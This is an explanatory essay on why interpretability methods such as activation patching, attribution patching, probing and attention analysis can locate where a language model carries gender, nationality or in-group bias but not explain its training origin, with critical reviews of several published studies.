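# Why interpretability methods can locate a language model's bias without explaining its cause

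## What it would mean to explain a model's bias

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running such a function repeatedly. These models have biases, which are systematic differences in their outputs that depend on something that should not matter, such as a name, a nationality, the framing of a question or the position of an answer in a list. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network, and researchers can often use its methods to locate the parts that carry a bias. Whether locating those parts explains the bias depends on what counts as an explanation.

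The most familiar biases are social. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), the open model Apertus-8B-Base completed sentences about people with women's or men's names, such as "After receiving their degree, Lisa wants to become a". "Doctor" split 59.3% to 40.7% in favour of the men's names, while "lawyer" was almost evenly split. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 models and found that nearly all of them overused "she" for stereotypically female occupations and "he" for stereotypically male ones. Some older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, used "she" in over 45% of completions about female-stereotyped jobs and "he" in under 4%.

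Other biases have nothing to do with social groups. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, study biases of judgement like those psychologists find in people. For example, a model may recommend a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two rates are equivalent. Other biases are purely mechanical. A model choosing from a list may pick the first option more often than its content warrants. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, guarded against this in a study of pronouns by listing the masculine option first in half the trials and the feminine option first in the other half.

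All of these definitions concern outputs only. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) explicitly defines a model as biased if its response changes with group membership while everything else stays the same, whatever mechanism produces the change. A researcher can therefore establish that a model is biased without knowing how it works internally. Deciding what "should not matter" also requires a judgement that no measurement can supply, since a patient's sex is irrelevant to some medical questions and highly relevant to others.

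### From paired prompts to a score

Researchers usually measure a bias with pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. Itzhak and colleagues call the neutral prompt the control and the one with the added detail the treatment. One of their tests is for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to shift a later estimate. The control question is which allocation level the model would choose, and the treatment puts another question before it, whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the average treatment answer minus the average control answer, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the answers moved in the direction of the human bias, and a score near zero means they did not move systematically.

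A pronoun test can measure bias without such a pair. Kumar and colleagues took 360 sentence templates about people in various roles, blanked out the pronoun and made models choose between a masculine and a feminine one. A doctor version might read: "The doctor called to tell the patient that BLANK had read the scan." The score is the share of runs with a feminine pronoun, and an unbiased model would score one half. Using one half as the baseline is a choice. If the baseline were the actual share of women among doctors, the same outputs would show a different amount of bias.

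If a model's answer changes when one detail of a prompt is changed, that detail may not be the cause, because rewording alone can change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was probably sensitivity to rewording of any kind. They propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless edit of about the same length. Some biases still appear in this comparison. When models had to guess people's occupations from short biographies, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender effect in a consistent direction.

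The context around a prompt also affects the measured bias. Kumar and colleagues put one extra sentence in front of their templates, with a pronoun that referred to the other person in the scene and gave no information about the person in question. The correlation between the models' choices and cultural stereotypes weakened or vanished, and the irrelevant pronoun became the best predictor of the answer. According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), prompts that look like a gender test make models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". The source of the score matters too, since it can come from the probabilities a model computes for "he" and "she" or from the text it produces. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) cautions that probability scores may not represent a model's behaviour in use. Interpretability work relies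 heavily on probabilities because most of its methods analyse the choice of a single next word.

These measurement problems also affect explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a careful description of the phenomenon. If a "gender effect" is really an effect of rewording, someone who looks inside the model for its source will find parts that respond to rewording and mislabel them as parts that respond to gender.

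### The parts of a transformer and the stages of training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks.

The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward network) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Researchers often associate attention heads with moving information and MLP blocks with recalling facts, though this division is rough.

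Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which links all the layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from one layer to the next in this way, leaving out a normalising operation:

x(l+1) = x(l) + Attn(x(l)) + MLP(x(l) + Attn(x(l)))

Here x(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

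Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream's final state is the embedding plus every block's contribution. It is therefore reasonable to ask how much a particular head or MLP block contributed to "he" rather than "she". In "The doctor called to tell the patient that", the next token depends on the numbers at the position of "that". The word "doctor" appears several tokens earlier, and only attention heads can bring its information to the final position, because MLP blocks process each position separately.

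The numbers that a part outputs while processing a given input are its activations, and they change with every prompt. The adjustable numbers inside the parts are the weights, which stay fixed once training is over. Training begins from random weights. At each step an algorithm measures the error on a batch of examples and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

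In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a vast body of text. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the result into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example requests with good answers, and they often add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers of the kind that human raters liked. Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and researchers control this randomness with a number called the random seed.

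A bias could enter at any of these points. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that each stage may amplify, preserve or dampen a bias from an earlier stage, and that human raters may introduce new ones.

### Location, mechanism and training origin

The question of why a model writes "he" for the doctor combines three questions. The first is about location, or which internal parts change the bias when altered. The second is about mechanism, or how those parts turn "doctor" into a higher probability for "he". The third is about training origin, or which data, rewards, architecture or chance events made the model learn this computation.

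Suppose that researchers run the doctor sentence and overwrite the activations of a few MLP blocks at the word "doctor" with activations from another run, a technique called activation patching. The gap between "he" and "she" closes. They have a location. But several quite different computations could sit there:

- The blocks hold a stored association and add something like "male" whenever the word is "doctor".
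- The blocks register that the job has high status, and attention heads further up turn high status into "he".
- The blocks only register that the word refers to a person, and later layers supply "he" for any person of unstated gender.

Patching would give the same result in all of these cases, but they have different implications for other professions. If the model has a general default to "he", it should also use "he" for nurses. If it associates "he" with high status, it should use "he" for judges and for a prestigious profession that the experimenters have just made up. A stored association with "doctor" implies nothing about any of these professions. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to find out what the activations represent, for instance with sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations up into separate concepts), and then test their interpretation on other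 sentences.

Suppose researchers conclude that the bias comes from a stored association. They would still need to explain how the model acquired it. The pre-training text may have paired "doctor" with "he" more often than with "she". The example answers in fine-tuning may have done the same, or the raters may have preferred answers that did. The bias may also be partly an accident of the random seed, strong in this model but faint in another trained the same way with a different seed. The patching experiment can't distinguish between these causes because it tests only the finished weights.

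Starting from the training data does not help much either. A count showing that most doctors in the training text are called "he" would make pre-training a likely cause of the bias. We still would not know whether the model learned a fact about doctors or a rule about status, or in which layers. The count would not even determine the size of the bias. Biderman and colleagues consider an image generator that should show women in a given profession at the rate in US labour statistics. Setting the share of women in the training data to that rate does not achieve this, and they know of no training method that does.

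Most research has gone into the first two questions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate methods that identify where relevant information resides from methods that reveal how computations produce behaviour. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes how a trained model computes its output from how its algorithms emerged during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that interpretability has generally described the mechanisms networks learned, leaving room for work on how and why those mechanisms form. Some applied work skips the mechanism. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers more than 200 papers under a scheme that goes directly from locating the responsible parts to altering them. This approach is sensible for someone who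 wants a different output, and it can succeed without anyone learning what the parts were doing.

Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks are hard to explain because they are complex. They stress that one can record every weight, activation and gradient, and a researcher who has the weights and the training data can inspect any part of the network. But in their view, the data, the architecture and the learning rule interact over a whole training run in ways that are very difficult to follow.

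### Tests for a root-cause explanation

Explaining the root cause of a bias therefore means identifying both its mechanism and its origin in training, in enough detail to be useful. Three tests show whether an explanation meets this standard.

An explanation of a model's bias should predict the bias on new inputs. One that fits only the sentences researchers derived it from may describe little beyond those sentences. Biderman and colleagues propose a demanding version of this test, in which researchers change the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still applies but rival shortcuts no longer work, then check whether the prediction holds. In the doctor example, the made-up prestigious profession is such a test.

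An explanation of a model's bias should say what would remove the bias without other damage. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers of science value mechanistic explanations partly because knowing the responsible parts and activities shows how one might change the outcome. Changing only the biased outputs is much easier. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues cite this as a fix that left the underlying bias intact. But a failed repair does not by itself refute an explanation because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a causally validated mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control.

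Finally, the explanation should include what change in training would have prevented the bias. Researchers currently know least about this part. Biderman and colleagues describe fairness research as largely diagnostic, in that practitioners measure a bias after training and try to reduce it, but cannot work out in advance which change to the data would produce a chosen level of bias. Meeting this requirement alone would not be enough either, because someone could fit a curve to many past training runs and forecast a model's bias quite well without knowing what causes it.

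*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a valid explanation in that field, none of which concerns training history. The explanation must describe the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a continuous causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. Its intermediate steps must also match the model's activations layer by layer, which is stricter than requiring the right outputs. On this view, a complete account of the computation that leads from "doctor" to "he" also fully explains why the model makes that association.

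There is a good case that a mechanism can explain a model's bias without an account of how training produced it. A physiologist can explain how the heart pumps blood without mentioning how hearts evolved, and we don't usually consider that explanation incomplete. Simon and colleagues use the same comparison to argue the opposite, hoping that a theory of learning will do for the internals of networks what evolution did for biology. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Knowing the mechanism may well be enough to repair an existing model, but it is a poor guide to the next one. A developer who fully understands how one set of weights arrives at "he" still doesn't know whether a second model, trained on the same text from a different random seed, will do the same, or what to change in the text to prevent it.

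## Finding where a bias is carried

To find out which parts of a model carry a bias, researchers change the activations of only one part and check whether the biased output changes. The simplest such change is an ablation, such as setting the part's output to zero. But the activations at the word "doctor" also encode that the text is English, that the word is the subject of the sentence and that it names a medical job. Zeroing them disturbs all of this, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to gender. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, instead recommend activation patching, which replaces the activations with those from a second, similar prompt. The experimenter can choose a prompt that changes one piece of information and keeps the others fixed.

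### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe this technique as three runs of the model. For the doctor sentence they would go as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The doctor called to tell the patient that", and the researcher saves the activations of every part.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The nurse called to tell the patient that", and the researcher records how strongly it now favours "he" over "she".
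3. In the restored run, the model processes the nurse sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the activations of one part, say a single attention head, with those saved from the doctor sentence.

If the preference for "he" comes back, this head carries something that distinguishes the doctor from the nurse and affects the pronoun. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head.

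The usual measure of the preference is a difference of logits. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that the logit of "he" exceeds that of "she" by 2.0 in the clean run, which makes "he" about 7.4 times as likely. In the corrupted run the difference is only 0.2, and restoring one head raises it to 1.1. The normalised effect of that head is

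effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.1 − 0.2) / (2.0 − 0.2) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means that restoring the head changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it brought back the whole preference. This head brought back half. The effects of different parts need not add up to 1, so the head is not necessarily responsible for half of the preference. If an early head passes its information to a later one, restoring either of them brings back the same share of the preference, and adding their effects counts that share twice.

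One can also patch in the other direction, putting activations from the nurse sentence into the doctor sentence to find the parts whose replacement removes the preference. Heimersheim and Nanda stress the difference between the two directions. Restoring shows which activations are sufficient to bring a behaviour back, and breaking shows which are necessary to keep it. Suppose the model writes "he" only when two heads both carry the right signal. Restoring one head does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, while breaking either one removes the preference. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the preference back, but breaking one has no effect.

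Patching a head normally affects every later part of the model. In path patching, a finer variant, the researcher lets the change reach only one chosen later part. This tests the connection between the two parts and can show whether a head influences the output directly or only through another head.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Activation patching entered language-model research through a study of gender bias. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed the idea from the statistics of cause and effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which acts on the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, and causal mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through it from the effect that does not. Vig and colleagues treated the neurons and attention heads of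 a language model as mediators between the prompt and the pronoun. (A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activations.)

Their measure of bias is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio:

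total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Vig and colleagues measured a neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man" instead. This is activation patching, with the result on a different scale. They measured the direct effect by replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

The experiment used 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions, and tested five versions of GPT-2 with between 82 million and 1.56 billion weights. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in the same network with random weights. Training therefore created the sensitivity, but the comparison doesn't show which data did so. Patching about 4% of the neurons had the same effect as patching all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word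 embeddings and the first layer.

To study attention heads, the researchers used longer sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of all 144, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. Two other models that predict the next word showed similar patterns. The patterns were less consistent in BERT and related models, which fill in blanks. In one large BERT model, the effect looked concentrated or spread out depending on how the researchers scored the candidate answers.

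These results showed that a small part of a network can account for most of a measured bias. This is consistent with a study, summarised in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), that gave every head a bias score and found that a small subset contributed disproportionately. But two features of the 2020 experiment make it harder to conclude that these parts carry a stereotype.

The choice of comparison word affects what patching finds. Patching finds the parts of a model that process the difference between two prompts, and "nurse" and "man" differ in more than stereotype, since a model should prefer "he" after "The man said that". Some of the neurons that Vig and colleagues found may register only that a man is male, which any competent model of English has to do.

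The scale used to measure an effect also matters. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another because the single-neuron effects in GPT-2 small summed to only 4.0, while patching all the neurons together gave 112.3. But these effects are proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities, and such changes multiply. If ten neurons each independently add 0.3 to the logit difference, each alone raises the ratio by 35%, an effect of 0.35, and the ten effects sum to 3.5. Together the neurons add 3.0 to the logit difference, which multiplies the ratio by 20 and gives an effect of 19. Some of the apparent reinforcement could therefore come from this multiplication. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold under several other metrics.

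### Estimating many effects at once

Exact patching is slow because it takes a separate run for every part and every prompt. Testing 144 heads on 500 prompts takes 72,000 runs, and connections between parts far outnumber the parts themselves. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which uses two forward runs and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching every connection.

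The idea is to replace a curve with its tangent. Let L be the metric, for example the logit difference between "he" and "she", and let e be the activation that passes along one connection, or edge. Patching changes e from its clean value to its corrupted value. If the change is small, or if L responds to it in a straight line, then

L(e_corrupted) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The last term is the edge's attribution score, and ∂L/∂e is the gradient, the rate at which L changes as e changes. If e is a single number that falls from 3 to 1, and the gradient at 3 is 0.4, the estimated change in L is (1 − 3) × 0.4 = −0.8. The two forward runs supply all the clean and corrupted activations. The backward pass, the same calculation used in training, produces the gradient for every edge at once. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by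 absolute value and keep the top k as the circuit.

They tested the method on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand, and overall it recovered those circuits better than a slower method that used real patching. But the individual scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large. For the outlying edges the researchers examined, the true curve flattened as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the tangent overestimated the effect.

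The opposite error occurs where the curve is flat at the clean activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the gradient there is close to zero, so the score is too, however much the activation matters. A common remedy, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this corrects the underestimation of edges in flat regions. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different rule for passing credit backwards through the network. This approximates real patching more closely and takes the same amount of compute.

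How large are the errors in practice? Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important parts, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it. Most of the error came from the way the later layers respond to the change, and the curvature at the patched part itself was almost useless for predicting it. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term that measures how the whole remaining network bends the curve:

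corrected estimate = (change in activation) · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The correction moved the misplaced head up to 12th. It helped a great deal on most tasks but little on factual recall, where the error for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 53% to 51%.

The five factual tasks had errors between 42% and 69%, most of them well above those on the grammatical and numerical tasks. This could matter for bias research, because an association between "doctor" and "he" may well resemble a stored fact more than a rule of grammar, but none of these studies measured the error on a bias task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few parts of the network account for most of the error, and that these parts are the same across many prompts. Exact measurements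 on a limited set of prompts can therefore correct the estimates on many others, which cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. More simply, Syed and colleagues advise using the estimate to discard most of the network, then running real patching on what remains.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Probing is an older way to look for information about gender inside a model, and it takes less computation. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as the gender of a name in the prompt, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Vig and colleagues object that the model may never use this information, and that a successful probe may have learned to identify the property during its own training rather than detecting it in the model's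 representations.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) show how much presence and use can differ. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One had more of the features linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other had fewer. Models answered requests in the women-associated style with simpler and less formal text. In a further experiment, each request also asked the model to sign off with a common man's or woman's name.

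Probes on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished the two writing styles with 99% accuracy and identified the gender of the sign-off name with 72% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the name had almost no effect on the responses, while the writing style had a consistent one. A researcher with only the probe results would have concluded that the model encoded both style and gender, and might have attributed a bias to the names that they did not cause. The comparison is imperfect because the paper's output results come from GPT-4 unless it names another model, and names may affect GPT-4 and Llama differently.

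Only an intervention on the activations can show that a model uses the information in them. Probes can still suggest where to intervene. Once patching has shown that a part of the model matters, researchers can also use probes to check what kind of information that part could be supplying.

### Following attention to the compared words

A third approach examines the weights that attention heads assign to earlier positions in the text. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, apply it to questions that force a choice between two people without giving evidence for either. Their example describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab, then asks, "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" They measure bias as the probability of the more likely answer divided by the probability of the other, a ratio that would be 1 in an unbiased model.

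Their method, ATLAS, measures attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For each layer, it averages the attention from this token to each person across all heads. If a word consists of several tokens, only the first counts. Adiga and colleagues tried ranking the layers by the difference between the attention to the likelier answer and the attention to the other, and by the attention to the likelier answer alone. They adopted the second ranking because it led to larger reductions in bias. It mostly picked out layers in the last third of the network.

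To test the ranking of layers, the researchers scaled down the attention to the more likely answer in the three highest-ranked layers, choosing for each prompt the scaling that brought the two answers' probabilities closest together. In GPT-J, this reduced the bias more than doing the same in random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked layers. GPT-J's score on age-related questions rose from 0.31 to 0.75, where 1 means no bias. The fluency of its text barely changed.

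This is good evidence that attention in those layers helps deliver the answer, but weaker evidence that the bias arises there. A layer that attends heavily to both people ranks high under the chosen rule even if it treats them alike. Reducing attention to the favoured answer will also have more effect where there is more of it to reduce, whatever made the model favour that answer. The preference for "grandfather" may already be in the residual stream before these layers, and because the method examines only attention, it cannot detect MLP blocks that put it there. So the late layers that Adiga and colleagues found do not contradict the early neurons and middle heads that Vig and colleagues found. The two teams studied different biases and models and measured different things.

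### Choices made before the search

Every search for where a bias is carried depends on choices the researcher makes before looking inside the model, and different choices can lead the researcher to different parts of it.

Researchers first have to choose a metric, and the choice changes the size of the measured effect. In the worked example, restoring the head gave an effect of 0.5 in logits. When the same three runs are scored by how many times likelier "he" is than "she", the scores are 7.4, 1.2 and 3.0, and the effect drops to 0.29. Probabilities have a similar problem. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a part which adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, and they generally prefer logit differences. But logit differences have a weakness that is especially important when studying bias. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately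 pushes all answers towards equal probability, so a broken model scores as fair on most bias metrics. Researchers can catch this by checking the logits of "he" and "she" separately.

A metric can also be too broad. After their probes, Van Koevering and Field used patching, replacing a whole layer's activations and measuring how much the distribution over all possible next tokens changed. The change was greatest in layers 0 to 7, so they concluded that the early layers matter most for writing style. But the measure counts any change in the output, whether or not it is related to the bias, and replacing all of an early layer's activations is close to replacing the prompt. The effect was also fairly similar across layers, falling only from about 6.5 in the early layers to 5.4 in layer 22.

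The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the network the search finds. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" finds parts that respond to differences between the two professions, in status as well as stereotyped gender. Replacing it with "woman" finds parts that respond to explicit gender. Some researchers add random noise to the word's embedding instead of choosing another word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend replacing words.

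The parts tested can also vary in size, from whole layers to attention heads, neurons or single connections. Smaller parts give a more precise location, but each may have too little effect to notice, as with single neurons in GPT-2.

Finally, the researcher needs a cut-off for deciding which parts of the model count as carrying the bias. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Adiga and colleagues always took three layers, and Vig and colleagues added heads until they matched the full effect. A finding such as "ten heads carry the bias" therefore depends partly on the cut-off. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest instead reporting the trade-off between how much of the behaviour is recovered and how many parts are used, since recovering 80% with 1% of the parts is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability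 Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for patching studies that includes repeating the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, random seeds and sets of prompts.

If the result survives these checks, a high score supports the causal claim that, on prompts like these, replacing this activation with that one changes this metric by this amount. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies mediation analysis to gender bias in models that also process images, claims only this much and does not claim to have identified the pathways that the model naturally uses. A high score also doesn't mean that the part produces the biased information, because activation patching also picks out places that only route or collect a signal, as *Weight Patching* (2026) points out. The head with an effect of 0.5 might produce the association between doctors and "he", or it might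 copy that association from an earlier MLP block.

A part of a model can pass several tests and still not have the role a researcher assigns to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5, needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the selected heads damaged the answers, and probes could read task information from heads selected in this way. Restoring the activations of the leading head in the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But when Quirke moved that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the score of the addition answer rose no more than in a control where both prompts involved the same operation. The head was carrying general context from the first prompt, not an instruction to add. A researcher could apply the same test to a head that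 supposedly carries "doctors are male" by moving its activations into a sentence about someone else and comparing the result with a transfer from a sentence about a doctor whom the text has already called "she".

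## What two studies of bias circuits found

Two studies have searched for the circuits behind a social bias using edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each connection in a network, for all connections at once. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied nationality and gender bias. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, used a similar method to study the tendency to speak better of "us" than of "them". Both teams conclude that a small part of the network carries the bias, that further training changes which part this is, and that the model also uses this part for ordinary language. Their tables support the claim that the part changes better than the claim that it is small.

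### Prompts, scores and corruptions

Chandna and colleagues gave three models (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2) the prompt "Afghan people are so" and its equivalent for 223 other nationalities. They took the ten likeliest next words, attached each to the prompt and had a separate sentiment classifier label the result positive or negative. For gender, they put 320 professions into sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and sorted the likely next words into stereotypically male, stereotypically female and neutral. They tried two scores, averaged over all prompts:

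L1 = P(positive words) − P(negative words)

L2 = P(positive words)

Here P is the total probability of such words among the top ten, and in the gender tests "male" and "female" replace "positive" and "negative". To create the corrupted prompts, the researchers replaced the nationality with "Abc" or with "Emirati", a nationality for which they had seen no bias. They replaced the profession with "xyz" or with "broadcaster", which produced the most gender-neutral predictions. Most of their results use L2 with "Emirati" and "broadcaster".

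Neither score compares one group with another. A model that praised every nation equally would score as high as one that praised some more than others, and Llama-2 leaned positive for 216 of the 224 nationalities. It also leaned male for 298 of the 320 professions, which is what a general default to "he" would produce. The corrupted prompts add some comparison, because patching detects only what differs between, for example, "Afghan" and "Emirati".

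Prama and colleagues studied the same three models and Llama-3 8B. They combined 165 identities with four sentence patterns to make 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They used a list of words that people had rated for happiness from 1 to 9, rather than a classifier, and counted words above 6 as positive and words below 4 as negative. One corruption replaces the identity with "abc", and the other replaces "We" with "They".

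For their main results, Prama and colleagues chose L1 and the "abc" corruption, because small circuits found this way came closest to the full model's score. This choice is awkward for a study of "us" and "them" because "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and "Consider yourself abc. We are so" both contain "We", so patching between them picks out connections that respond to the identity. They describe the pronoun swap as the corruption that isolates the group framing. The main circuits may therefore reflect identities such as liberals, nurses and Yankees fans more than the difference between "we" and "they".

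Another doubt is that the researchers built the circuits from next-word scores, which may not show the expected bias. On L1, the "they" prompts score higher than the "we" prompts in all four models, for instance 0.246 against 0.175 in Llama-2. If a high score means positive words in both cases, as the paper's discussion of other benchmarks implies, the next-word predictions favor "they", the opposite of the expected bias. The expected bias does appear in longer text. In 30-token continuations of 75 matched pairs of prompts, the "we" versions were more positive in every model, by 0.108 in Llama-2 and by just under 0.06 in the others.

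### How concentrated the bias is

Chandna and colleagues removed edges in order of rank, starting with the highest. L2 had dropped by more than 90% by the time they had removed 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. They conclude that "a few edges" encode the bias, but 40% of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges is about 13,000, and 60% of GPT-2 Large's 810,703 is nearly half a million. The study also doesn't compare these results with removing edges at random, which might make L2 drop steeply too, because L2 falls whenever damage spreads the model's probability over more words.

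The paper also compares the score of the full model with the score of the important edges alone. The gap is 0.04 for GPT-2 Small on nationalities with a positive bias and 0.21 for Llama-2. For Llama-2 on professions with a male bias, the gap is 1.06. Two sums of probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the published figures must be on some other scale or contain an error.

The two studies also found bias in different layers. Chandna and colleagues found the important edges for GPT-2 Small in layers 2 to 6, and those for Llama-2 in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of its 32 layers. Prama and colleagues used the same method on the same two models and found peaks at layers 8 and 9 in GPT-2 Small and around layer 20 in Llama-2. The studies measured different biases with different scores, so both sets of results can be right, but they mean that no single set of layers can be called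 the location of GPT-2 Small's social bias.

To test how small a circuit could be, Prama and colleagues kept only the top 30 edges and measured how far the score moved from that of the full model. These are the results for the "we" prompts, with the gap also expressed as a share of the full score:

| Model | Full score | Gap with 30 edges | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 61% |
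| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 86% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 81% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 64% |

Prama and colleagues rank Llama-2 as the best-recovered model because it has the smallest absolute gap. That gap is small mainly because Llama-2 had the smallest initial score, and as a share of the score it is the second largest. They also prefer L1 because its absolute gaps are smaller than those for L2, but in three of the four models the L2 gap is a smaller share of the score.

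Recovering 39% of a score with 30 of 32,491 edges is less remarkable if a circuit with no edges also recovers a good deal, as it probably does. If the removed edges take their values from the corrupted prompt, a model with every edge removed is in effect running on "Consider yourself abc. We are so", and it may well continue with a positive word. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) address this problem in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a study of anchoring by irrelevant numbers. They subtract the score with no edges from the scores of the circuit and of the full model, then divide the first difference by the second. This measure, which they call faithfulness, works like the normalised effect of a patched head. Prama and colleagues do not subtract the score with no edges, so their gaps cannot be converted into shares of the bias.

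Their most striking graph shows the total attribution score dropping by at least 90% after the removal of the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3. But the researchers had ranked the edges by that same score, and removing the highest scores first makes the total fall quickly whenever the scores are very unequal. When the researchers measured the bias itself, they found that patching the top 1% of edges reduced it by 3.2% in GPT-2 Small, 14.8% in GPT-2 Large, 26.4% in Llama-2 and 35.6% in Llama-3. Patching the same number of edges, chosen at random from highly active ones, reduced it by between 1.6% and 9.9%.

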